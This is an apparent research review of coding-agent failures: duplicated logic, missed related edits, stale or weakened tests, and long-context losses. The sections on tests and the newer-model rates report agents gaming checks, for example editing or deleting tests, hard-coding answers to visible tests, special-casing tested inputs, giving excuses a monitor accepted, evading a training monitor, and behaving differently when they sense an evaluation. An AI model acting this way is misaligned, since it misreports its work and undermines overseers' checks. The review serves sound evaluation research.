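Whether the agent notices may depend on what it searches for. A search for `invoice_total` finds that function and the code that calls it, but not `amount_due`. A search for `tax_rate` finds both.

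The existing tests may not catch the mistake either. After the change, a test of the screen checks for €1.16 and passes. A test of the export, left over from the second request, checks for €1.17 and also passes. That test would fail if the agent corrected the export.

A test that compares both totals for the same invoice would catch the disagreement, but only on some invoices. The two rounding rules always agree on an invoice with one line. If the fractions of a cent are spread evenly, the rules differ on about a third of invoices with three lines, so a test of 20 random ones would almost certainly catch the problem.

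### Copies that human developers left behind

Researchers worried about copied code before coding agents existed. For *Do Code Clones Matter?* (2009), Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues searched five systems written in C#, Cobol and Java for near copies. They reviewed more than 700 groups of these copies with the systems' developers, who judged whether the differences were intentional and whether they were faults. The developers confirmed 107 faults, and nearly half of the unintentional differences were faulty. In one example, somebody had added a check for a missing value to one copy of a function but not to the other, which could still crash.

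Most of the groups had no confirmed fault, so a difference between copies is only a hint that something is wrong. In *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults*, Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2016) found faults in a similar share of near copies (17%) in three Java systems. But the developers had changed most of the near copies at the same time and fixed half of the faults consistently. Wagner and colleagues saw signs that developers in two cases knew about the copies, which might explain the weak link between copies and faults.

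An agent that starts each request in a new session has no such memory.

### How often agents rewrite what already exists

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark that measures this. It has 75 chains of five requests each, set in five Python libraries. The reference solution to each request calls functions that already exist, and the researchers check whether the agent calls them too. Some of these functions come with the library, and the requests never name them. The agent wrote the others for earlier requests, and each new request lists those and encourages the agent to use them. The agent starts each request in a new session, but works on the code it left behind.

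The table has the results for OpenCode, one of the two harnesses. The last column is the share of chains in which the agent had rewritten at least one existing function by the fifth request.

| Model | Library functions reused | Own functions reused | Tests passed | Chains with a rewritten function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.6% | 67.0% | 80.1% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 75.7% | 86.4% | 91.6% | 25.3% |
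| Qwen3.7-plus | 50.5% | 67.8% | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.1% | 73.7% | 81.0% | 50.7% |

An agent might fail to reuse a function because it never found it, or because it found it but wrote something else. Ma and colleagues tell these cases apart by recording which code the agent opened. With library functions, a large part of the problem was that agents didn't look at the existing code. Averaged over both harnesses, they read at least some of the code for 83.6% of the relevant library functions at the first request, but only 35.4% at the fifth.

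Agents did open nearly all of the functions they had written themselves at every request, yet the share they reused fell from 83.9% at the second request to 69.1% at the fifth. Better search would not have prevented this decline. Agents may sometimes have had a good reason not to reuse a function, such as an error in it, but Ma and colleagues did not examine the reasons.

The share of chains with a rewritten function rose from 13.8% after the first request to 50.8% after the fifth, while the pass rates hardly moved. This share is cumulative, so its rise doesn't by itself show that the problem gets worse. If each request had a 13.8% chance of adding a rewritten function, regardless of what came before, 52% of chains would have one after five requests. Agents therefore seem to have added duplicates at a fairly steady rate. The fall in how often they reused their own functions is better evidence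 of a decline, although the later requests are also different tasks.

The 50.8% isn't a good estimate for ordinary work. A language model wrote the requests so that each one after the first had about four existing functions to reuse, which is probably more than most small changes offer. The measure also misses many rewritten functions. It counts an existing function as rewritten only if the agent's code calls at least 80% of the functions it calls, without calling the function itself. It also ignores functions that make fewer than three calls, not counting calls to Python's built-in functions. The two invoice totals would not count, because `invoice_total` calls only one function that isn't built in.

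Qwen3.7-plus reused 67.8% of its own functions when it was given a short description of each one, compared with 30.0% when it had no information about earlier requests. With the complete source code of its earlier work, it reused only 29.2%, and 94.7% of the chains had a rewritten function by the end. The descriptions came with encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code did not, so the encouragement may have mattered more than the format. With the descriptions, the agent also explored less, and its reuse of library functions was 50.5%, compared with 58.9% when it had no information.

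### Small programs with an obvious place for the change

In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly. They wrote 21 small C++ cases, each with a sensible solution and a tempting shortcut, and graded the results with hidden tests of behaviour and hidden checks of structure. They ran 23 configurations of models such as GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. About half the configurations were agents, which could read files but not run anything.

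Three of the cases are about reuse, and the average pass rate on them was 31.9%. That average is misleading, because 22 of the 23 configurations passed the same case and none passed either of the other two.

In one of the cases that no agent passed, the program can already filter records and has code that reads and validates each filter. The agent is asked to add support for filters typed on one line, such as `status=open, priority=3`. A good solution splits up the line and passes the parts to the existing code. The shortcut is to write a second parser with its own number checks and error messages. Anyone who later changed which priorities are valid would then have to update both the existing code and the new parser.

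It is unclear how many of the failed attempts on these cases worked but duplicated logic. The structural check for the filter case looks for signs such as `std::stoi`, a C++ function that turns text into a number, and an attempt could also fail on behaviour alone. In the other case that no attempt passed, 16 of 23 attempts worked but had poor structure according to the paper's text, but its table of outcomes lists none.

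Two further cases test state ownership, meaning that only one part of the program may update a given piece of stored data. If two parts update it, both need the same rules. The pass rate across the two cases was 58.7%, but the results again differed widely between them. All 23 configurations passed the case about a cache, where the existing code made it clear where the change belonged. Only four passed the other, which involved several successive changes.

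In a simpler case, agents had to extend a function that adds two numbers so that it supported more number types, one step at a time. In 17 of 23 attempts, they wrote a separate copy of the function for each type, although a single C++ function can handle them all. Each copy is one line, `return a + b`, so the practical harm is small. But Zhu and colleagues point out that once this pattern exists, an agent may extend it at each later step.

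### Duplication in real projects

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people across 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a language model to turn each function into a list of numbers that reflects what it does. Comparing these lists can detect independent rewrites as well as copies. For each pull request, they looked for the new function most similar to one already in the project, leaving out functions that a separate tool identified as moved or renamed.

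The average similarity was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. Both averages are low for the best match in a whole project, probably because many pull requests added no new function and scored zero. If so, part of the gap may exist only because agents add new functions more often. A pull request with many new functions also has more chances of a close match.

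Huang and colleagues also analysed the tone of review comments across a larger set of Python projects. Reviewers were less often angry or disgusted about agents' pull requests than about people's. The researchers take this as a sign that reviewers overlook the duplication, but the tone of a comment is weak evidence of what the reviewer noticed.

The most widely quoted figures come from GitClear, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work. *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), an article in the trade publication LeadDev, reports that GitClear, working with GitKraken, analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. GitClear counted a duplicate whenever five or more meaningful lines in a row were repeated, a method that finds copied code but misses the same logic written differently. Compared with the period before AI tools, duplication was up 81%,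 and moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign of reuse, was down 70%. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, said that the latest rise in duplication was smaller than before.

An earlier GitClear report covered 211 million changed lines from private repositories and 25 large open-source projects. GitClear's *AI Research Background* reports that over about four years, copied lines rose from 8% to 18% of changes and moved lines fell from 25% to under 10%. LeadDev, citing the same research, reports an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks during 2024 alone. An eightfold rise in one year and an 81% rise over several years are almost certainly different measurements, so the size of the increase depends heavily on what GitClear counted and where.

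These figures compare periods, not AI-written code with human-written code. For its earlier work, GitClear took each year's level of AI use from developer surveys, according to its slides in LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025). In the 2026 research, a quarter of commits were AI-assisted. If those commits were no larger than the others and nothing else had changed, they would need about 4.2 times the old rate of duplication to raise the total by 81%. That seems high, so other changes probably contributed.

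Measuring each developer's AI use directly would help, and GitClear has started to do this. But Harding (2026), in *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output*, notes that the heaviest users are often senior engineers or work at start-ups, so their code may differ for reasons other than AI.

Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, found no such increase. They measured 50 long-lived open-source projects, all with traces of agent use, at three points in time:

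| Median share of duplicated lines | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Java projects | 6.40% | 6.25% | 6.35% |
| 25 Python projects | 3.35% | 4.30% | 3.55% |

Both results could be true. GitClear counts duplication in new changes, while Marchezan and colleagues measure whole programs, in which a few years of changes may be a small part of the code. Developers may also remove some copies later, and agents may have written only a little of the code in these projects. The stable medians are reassuring about large, established projects, but they may not apply to a small program written mostly by an agent, which doesn't have as much older code.

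Individual examples of duplicated code date from both before and after coding agents arrived. In 2021, the text-labelling tool doccano had nearly the same deletion function in two files. In 2026, a sample project from Microsoft's Azure team had two functions that looked up a workspace's identifier in almost the same way, one in the main code and one in the tests.

In November 2026, DesignVerse, a start-up that sells a coding system for large companies, published results from testing two widely used agents on 15 private codebases, each 15 to 20 years old and with more than a million lines. The agents used in-house components 55% to 59% of the time, compared with 92% for DesignVerse's system (Constantin, 2026, *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*). The comparison is weak evidence of what caused the gap, because DesignVerse's system both received company documents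 and ran on a different model. A task also counted as a failure if the agent invented a library or chose a public one, and neither is quite the same as writing a second version of existing logic.

### Whether agents update every copy

These studies all measure how much agents duplicate code or fail to reuse it. No published study appears to have followed agent-written duplicates until the copies diverged and caused a fault. RepoReuse comes close, because its code carries over from one request to the next, but Ma and colleagues didn't request a change to a duplicated rule and then test every place that implements it.

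There is evidence that agents miss related edits more generally. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, lists partial fixes among its types of failure, such as updating the JSON version of an output but not the XML version. In the parse_crontab case that Pan and colleagues describe, the agent repaired one function although the whole file needed the repair. In EvoCode-Bench, agents sometimes left old behaviour in place after a request that overturned it. None of these findings depends on the agent having written the duplicate itself.

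*WideSWE* (2026) tests changes that span several repositories, where some duplication is unavoidable. One task adds the same rule for continuing a trace (a record of a request's path through a system) to error-reporting libraries for Go, Python and Ruby. The researchers distinguish agents that missed a necessary change from agents that recognised one but didn't deliver it. In a related task covering only Python and Ruby, the agent edited both libraries but misread the rule in the same way in each. A test comparing the two libraries would have passed, so the invoicing tool also needs a test that checks the total against the correct amount.

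People miss related edits too. *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes* examined changes to open-source projects that developers later had to complete. In 49.5% of the incomplete changes in this 2026 dataset, developers had missed only one file. The project's history contained a clue for 69.7% of the missed files, because developers had often changed them together with the files they did remember.

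An agent could use the same clue, but it works badly for new duplicates because, as *GitCF* (2026) notes, methods of this kind need a rich version history. When the third request for the invoicing tool arrives, the export is one commit old, and nobody has yet changed its total and the screen's total together.

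## Tests that the agent rewrites, weakens or deletes

A test in the repository records what the program should do, but an agent that can edit the program can usually edit the test too. When a test fails, the agent can make it pass by changing either one, and sometimes the test is the right one to change.

### Four kinds of change to a test

The third request for the invoicing tool is to round tax once per invoice. This lowers the correct total of the invoice with three €0.35 lines from €1.17 to €1.16, so the agent has to change the expected total in the test as well.

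An agent may also find a test that was wrong from the start. If somebody typed €1.71 instead of €1.17, the test would fail on correct code, and the agent should correct the test and tell the user.

Test tampering is changing, skipping or deleting a test so that wrong code passes. Suppose the agent carries out the third request with Python's built-in `round` function, which rounds a half to the nearest even number. The tax of 10.5 cents becomes 10 instead of 11, and the total comes to €1.15. The agent could make the test pass by changing the expected total to €1.15, accepting any total between €1.10 and €1.20, or skipping or deleting the test.

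The agent can also write a new test that merely confirms what its code does. If it runs its faulty program, sees €1.15 and copies that amount into the test as the expected result, the test passes and the suite looks more thorough. The test will then fail if anyone fixes the rounding.

In a patch, the legitimate edit from 1.17 to 1.16 looks almost the same as an edit from 1.17 to 1.15. A reviewer can tell which is correct only by working out the total from the requirement. Deleting a test can also be legitimate. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study of six Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed.

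A test can still pass after a change but no longer properly check the updated behaviour. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark of how agents maintain tests, calls such a test stale. A rounding test that uses a one-line invoice would be stale after the third request, because both rounding rules give the same total. Milanese and colleagues report that Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode do worst on stale tests, because they mainly react to failures.

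Agents handle ordinary test updates fairly well. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) counts an update as successful if the new test passes on the changed code and fails on the old code. Three combinations of harness and model each succeeded on about 74% of tasks.

### How agents change tests in real projects

Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed traces of a coding agent with 95,759 that did not, all from 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. Almost the same share of each group changed test code (60.1% with agent traces and 59.4% without). Projects that use agents a lot may have different testing habits from those that don't, so the researchers also compared pull requests within each project, adjusting for the size of the pull requests.

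By that comparison, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent was involved. Agents added tests more often than people did, but they modified and deleted existing tests less often. The odds ratio was between 0.70 and 0.76 for modifying tests and between 0.51 and 0.77 for deleting them. If people modified existing tests in 40% of their pull requests, a ratio of 0.70 would mean that agents did so in 32% of theirs. When agents modified tests, they were more likely than people to add assertions, the individual checks inside a test.

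This is some evidence that agents don't routinely delete tests that get in their way. The lower rate of modification is harder to interpret, because an agent that changes few tests may be leaving valid tests alone or failing to update outdated ones. The study also covers only merged pull requests, which excludes any tampering that reviewers rejected, and the researchers did not judge whether each edit was justified.

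*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to make programs faster. Of the test files that agents touched in the 472 fixes that changed tests, they modified 69% and added 24%. For Codex, the share of modified files was 85%, but most of these were golden files in a single project. A golden file stores a program's earlier output, and a test compares the current output with it. Regenerating the file replaces every expected result in it with the program's current output. This is correct if the output was supposed to change, but otherwise the agent has turned a fault into the expected result, possibly in hundreds of places.

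Tests in agents' pull requests often change before the work is finished. In *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026), later commits revised the original test files in 4% of Codex's pull requests that included tests, 33% to 49% of those by Claude, Cursor and Copilot, and 59% of those by Devin. The researchers could not reliably tell whether a person or the agent made these revisions.

### How many faults agents' tests catch

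One way to judge tests is to deliberately add faults to the program and see whether the tests fail. The share of these faults that the tests catch is called their mutation score.

In *TestEvo-Bench*, agents wrote new tests for 746 tasks based on code changes. 77.5% of the time, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote tests that passed on the new code and failed on the old. Most of the remaining tests passed on both versions, so they couldn't detect whether the change had been made. The tests that passed caught 55% to 57% of the faults deliberately added to the code (their mutation score). Some of these faults don't affect what a program does, so a perfect score is unrealistic, and the figures don't show that people would have done better.

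A test also has to run the new code to catch a fault in it. Dipongkor and colleagues, as summarised by Milanese and colleagues, studied pull requests that changed both code and tests. Agents' tests increased the share of new lines run by tests in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones.

Tests with a high mutation score can still expect the wrong results. A test that expects the wrong result of €1.15 would fail if someone broke the faulty calculation further, so it would score well. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes cases in which an agent's patch and test "agree on the same incomplete interpretation of the issue". If a separate agent writes the tests without seeing the patch, the tests and patch are less dependent on each other, but both agents may still misread the request in the same way.

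### Programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones

An agent can leave every test unchanged and still produce a program that does much less than you would expect from the tests it passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 tasks in which an agent builds a program from a specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines, for a reader of the data format JSON, to about 110,000, for the core of an operating system.

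The agent can see one test suite, with an average of 59 tests, that checks each feature separately. A hidden suite, with an average of 93 tests, checks the same features in combination. According to Zhao and colleagues, the hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification. They measure the difference between the two:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In one task, an agent built a database that could join tables, group rows and filter the groups. It wrote separate code for each feature, and each feature passed its own tests. But the parts did not share information about the columns, so a query that needed all three features failed. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The invoicing tool would have a similar fault if discounts and tax worked on their own but the program charged tax on the full price of discounted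 lines.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests with almost every model, but Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. The gap was larger for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst-case gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. However, length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

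Zhao and colleagues call the gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for. The name is misleading if it suggests that the agents were gaming the tests. Suppose every feature passes its visible tests but has a 10% chance of failing in a situation they don't cover. A hidden test that combines four such features would pass only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so an agent that didn't game the tests would still have a gap of 34 points. Combining more features also takes more design work. When the researchers added visible tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on a compiler task.

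The researchers found that deliberate exploits were rare. In the most extreme one, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead stored the answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests but none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run kept the version with the stored answers, which had the higher score on the visible tests.

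A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human guidance, using a well-known collection of test programs, also did worse on hidden tests. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests for that task and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures came from faulty programs that the compiler should have rejected. Nobody had checked for this during development because the test collection contained only valid programs.

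SpecBench tests agents on writing new programs rather than maintaining existing ones, and its smallest tasks are about the size of a typical SWE-Maintain project. Its results suggest a moderate gap for small programs, mostly due to incomplete work.

### Tests that contradict the request

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed an earlier benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*, that an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. They took existing programming tasks and had a language model change the tests so that they contradicted the request. In one version, a single expected value is wrong, as if the invoicing test required €1.18. In the other, the tests require two different results for the same input.

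The researchers instruct the agent to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent that does this can't pass, so the ideal pass rate is 0%. Where the researchers had the developers' correct solution, they also ran the altered test on it and discarded the task if the solution still passed.

On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. The rates were generally lower on 103 short programming problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong value.

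When given contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder passed mainly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing code that treated the tested case differently from all others.

Some of the edits that Zhong and colleagues count as cheating made the tests correct again. In one example, the researchers had reversed a check in a test for scikit-learn. Claude Sonnet 3.7 restored the original check and added a comment explaining why. The edit disobeyed a direct instruction, but without that instruction it would have been a legitimate correction. Code that gives the tested case special treatment is worse, because it leaves the program wrong and the faulty test in place.

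The benchmark is therefore a good measure of whether agents obey instructions about tests, but a less reliable measure of how often they hide faults in ordinary work, where most tests are correct and agents can pass them without cheating.

### What one model did during training

*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) examined an agent's behaviour on tasks that could be solved honestly. The team built training tasks for a Qwen-Turbo model from real pull requests, and an automated reviewer checked the model's recorded runs on them for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. A run could show more than one kind.

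| Behaviour | Share of runs | Success rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing a patch by reasoning about how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the test settings or environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
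| Changing the tests or their expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Runs in which the agent changed the tests or their settings succeeded less often than the 60.0% average across all runs. The agent may have made these changes mainly when it was stuck. Retrieving an existing solution was the only behaviour linked to a much higher success rate.

The 3.7% covers a broad category, so it is not a clean measure of tampering. In the example the team gives, the agent noted that it was not supposed to change the tests, so it created a separate test file to reproduce the bug. Most developers would consider that good practice. In the example for test settings, the agent planned to skip a test on versions of a software framework where the feature didn't work, which is often correct.

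The Qwen Team then added a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour during training. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of runs that the monitor flagged fell from an average of 37.8% to 1.3%, and the share that succeeded without being flagged rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the team used the same monitor to train the model and to measure the result. The model could have learned to avoid the patterns that the monitor recognises.

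### Rates for newer models

Anthropic has tested its own models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. These rates aren't comparable with ImpossibleBench's because the tasks and prompts differ. Zhong and colleagues note that an earlier Anthropic card, for Opus 4.1, did not disclose how the company built or scored such tasks.

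Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes the new model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Both behaviors are relevant to test tampering, but neither is a measure of how often the model edits tests.

Independent results also suggest an improvement. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives results from a benchmark that tempts agents to take various shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 took them in about 10% of runs on average, and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, took them in about 30%. The author describes the work as very tentative. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

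But newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being evaluated. Fable 5.2's shortcut rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice told it that one of the tempting tasks was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes similar evidence from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Using readings from inside the model, the company found strong signs in 43% of the audit's transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and acted on that belief, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A low rate of test tampering in a benchmark may therefore underestimate how often the same model does it in a user's repository, though cheema notes that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect is or which way it goes.

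### Telling intent from confusion

An agent that changes a test may be knowingly hiding a fault, or it may have misunderstood what the user wanted. For example, the request to round tax once per invoice doesn't mention tests. An agent that changes the expected total to €1.15 may believe that the requirement changed and that its own result is now correct.

If agents cheat because they are confused, clearer instructions should help. Zhong and colleagues tested this on short problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when asked to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, whether or not the prompt also told them to pass all the tests. When the prompt told them to stop and report any faulty test, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%, which suggests that GPT-5 had mostly been unsure which instruction took priority. On the larger SWE-bench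 tasks, however, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

The harness may explain some of the remaining cases. It returned failed submissions to the agent for another attempt, even though the prompt included an instruction to stop if a test was faulty. When the researchers let agents end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Opus 4.1's changed much less. An agent has to notice a problem before it can report it, so GPT-5 could apparently tell that something was wrong in most of these tasks, but it often made the tests pass anyway when it couldn't ask for help.

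The form of the change also helps distinguish a misunderstanding from an attempt to get around the test. An agent that corrects a check and explains the change in a comment may have made an honest mistake, or may be right. Code that detects one particular test and behaves differently for it is much harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

An agent's explanation is less conclusive. In one ImpossibleBench task, Opus 4.1 was asked to stop a database tool from relying on outdated option names, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as backward compatibility, which keeps older uses of the program working. Claude Opus 4, acting as a monitor, accepted this reason. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

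Comparing the model's explanation with its code can settle some cases. In several runs that the automated grader had marked as cheating, peralice at first believed Fable 5.2's explanation and suspected a fault in the grader. But the code used slightly different numbers from those in the explanation, and the difference changed what the solution did.

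## Large contexts and long sessions

An agent can also fail because it has too much text to keep track of, or because the harness has discarded some of it. Developers often describe both as problems of "context", a word that can refer to four different quantities:

- the size of the repository
- the amount of text the agent reads for the current request
- the length of the session so far, including the output of every command and every abandoned attempt
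- the number of requirements still in force, such as the invoicing tool's rounding rule and the column order of its export

These quantities can grow separately. Assuming ten tokens per line, the largest SWE-Maintain project has about 1.3 million tokens, too many even for a million-token context window, but the median project has only about 17,000.

An agent's session can grow to contain more tokens than a small codebase. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 48 actions per task in Badertdinov and Golubev's comparison. If each action added 1,000 tokens, one request would add 48,000 tokens, nearly three times the size of the median project, and five requests in the same session would add 240,000. Long sessions can therefore cause problems even when the codebase is small enough for the agent to read.

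A single request seldom fills a large window, though. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), the model Qwen3.6 had eight minutes per coding task, and fewer than 1% of tasks reached the limit of a 262,144-token window.

### Damaged code or a forgotten conversation

An agent may fail at a later request because it damaged the code earlier or because it no longer remembers something. SWE-Maintain starts a new session for every request, so session length can't explain agents' losses there. In EvoCode-Bench, the code and the conversation both carry over, so either could cause a failure. *ChainSWE* separates the two causes by testing agents on the same bugs with and without the earlier conversation.

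The benchmark has 100 chains with a total of 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects. All but three of the chains have exactly three bugs, and the developers' fixes within a chain overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. Agents attempt every bug in three settings:

1. The code contains the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs.
2. The code contains the agent's own earlier fixes, and the agent starts a new session.
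3. The code contains the agent's own earlier fixes, and the agent keeps the full transcript of its work on them.

Averaged over seven models, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct earlier fixes, 36.5% when they started from their own earlier fixes, and 36.9% when they also kept the transcript of that work. Keeping the transcript made almost no difference, so the lower fix rate came from the state of the code.

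GPT-5.5 fixed fewer of the later bugs in a chain when it worked from its own code in new sessions. It fixed 62.5% of the first bugs, 40.5% of the second and 28.2% of the third. When it started from correct code, it fixed 61.2%, 70.4% and 75.9%, so the later bugs were not harder in themselves.

The share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0% when it built on correct earlier fixes to 17.0% when it built on its own. In a fully successful chain, the agent never builds on a failed fix, so the small difference agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that agents' performance drops most when the code they inherit already fails a test.

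The size of the overall loss is uncertain. An appendix breaks down the success rates by the dataset each bug came from, and those figures imply a fall from about 57% to 50%, a third as large as the fall in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Keeping the transcript makes little difference in either set of figures.

The sessions were also fairly short. Within a chain, an agent's context peaked at an average of 64,000 tokens with the full transcript, compared with 48,000 in new sessions. Most of the models had windows of 400,000 tokens or more. The experiment shows that remembering a few earlier fixes doesn't repair bad code, but it can't show what happens after several hundred thousand tokens.

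### Summaries and sub-agents

ChainSWE also compared three ways of handling a growing session. In the first, the harness kept everything. In the second, it summarised older messages once the session passed 50,000 tokens. In the third, the main agent described each change in ordinary language, and sub-agents, which are separate and often smaller models, viewed the files and wrote the edits. This kept long files out of the main agent's context window. The table shows the share of bugs GPT-5.5 fixed with each method.

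| Method | Correct earlier fixes | Own fixes, new session | Own fixes, transcript kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 69.1% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| Summaries | 68.1% | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Sub-agents | 62.5% | 35.2% | 43.4% |

When GPT-5.5 worked on its own code in new sessions, saving space with summaries lowered its score by 7 points, and saving space with sub-agents lowered it by 14. Keeping the transcript made up for much of this loss. The other six models gained almost nothing from the transcript.

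An agent that delegates its edits may never see the exact code, so it is less likely to notice that an earlier fix went wrong. Delegation can also hurt when the agent starts from correct code. In that setting, GPT-5.4-mini fixed 61.8% of the bugs with full history and only 36.2% with sub-agents.

The result for summaries is harder to explain. In new sessions, the text in the window peaked at an average of 42,000 tokens per chain, below the level that triggers a summary. Many sessions probably never had a summary, so part of the 7-point difference may be chance.

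### Edits that go too far or stop too early

ChainSWE distinguishes two ways in which an earlier fix spoils a later one. One is overshooting, where the agent changes code that the fix didn't need to touch. In amaranth, a Python toolkit for designing digital circuits, the developers' fix changed four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. A later bug involved two of those three files, and all eight of its tests failed.

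An agent undershoots when it leaves out part of a fix. In MONAI, a medical imaging library, the developers' fix for one issue changed five files. The agent edited only the two that the issue mentioned and left out supporting changes in the other three. It later made the right edit for another bug, but a test still failed because the test depended on one of the missing changes.

In about nine out of ten cases where the researchers could trace a later failure to a single shared file, the earlier patch had changed too little. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's entire patch for a bug was a new script that reproduced the problem. The patch left the faulty file unchanged, and the next fix to that file failed.

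Agents working in new sessions with full history failed 663 times on the second or third bug of a chain. In 318 of these cases (48%), the same agent had solved the bug when it started from correct code. The researchers attribute all 318 failures to the inherited code, but some may be due to chance, because an agent that solves a bug once can fail on a second attempt from the same code.

In 40% of the 318 cases, the agent's later edit broke a test that had been passing. In another 34%, the agent produced no usable patch, or the tests wouldn't load. In a Brazilian utilities library, for example, GPT-5.5 changed only two of the seven files a fix required, mostly to add an import. When it moved on to the next bug, the test suite failed to start.

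### More text to read

Earlier tests suggested models do badly when they must read a lot of code at once. In *LongCodeBench*, Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues (2025) gave models a bug report, the files the developers had changed to fix the bug, and enough random files from the same project to reach a chosen length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 29% of the bugs at 32,000 tokens and 3% at 256,000. Some of the bugs differed between lengths, which may account for part of the drop.

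The model in that test had to read the random files it was given, whereas a coding agent can choose what to read. *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents search tools and, in most cases, started them with only the project's introduction and a list of its files. Their performance held up well from 10,000 to a million tokens of code. The scores measure comprehension and efficiency, so they are weaker evidence that the resulting programs worked. But the contrast with LongCodeBench suggests that the size of the repository matters less than how much of it the agent has to read.

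*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the largest amount of text at which a model still reaches a chosen level of reliability on a given kind of work. This can be much shorter than the model's advertised context window. A model may find a single fact among 128,000 tokens and still be unreliable at a change that depends on how several files fit together. The same work cites a 2025 benchmark, LongCodeU, in which nine models got substantially worse at understanding code beyond 32,000 tokens. That is about 3,200 lines of code, nearly twice the length of the median SWE-Maintain project.

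The largest controlled declines come from office work. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, kept the instructions for 15 tasks the same and increased the amount of data that the agent had to explore:

| Model | Context window | Success with 8,000 tokens of data | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
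| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

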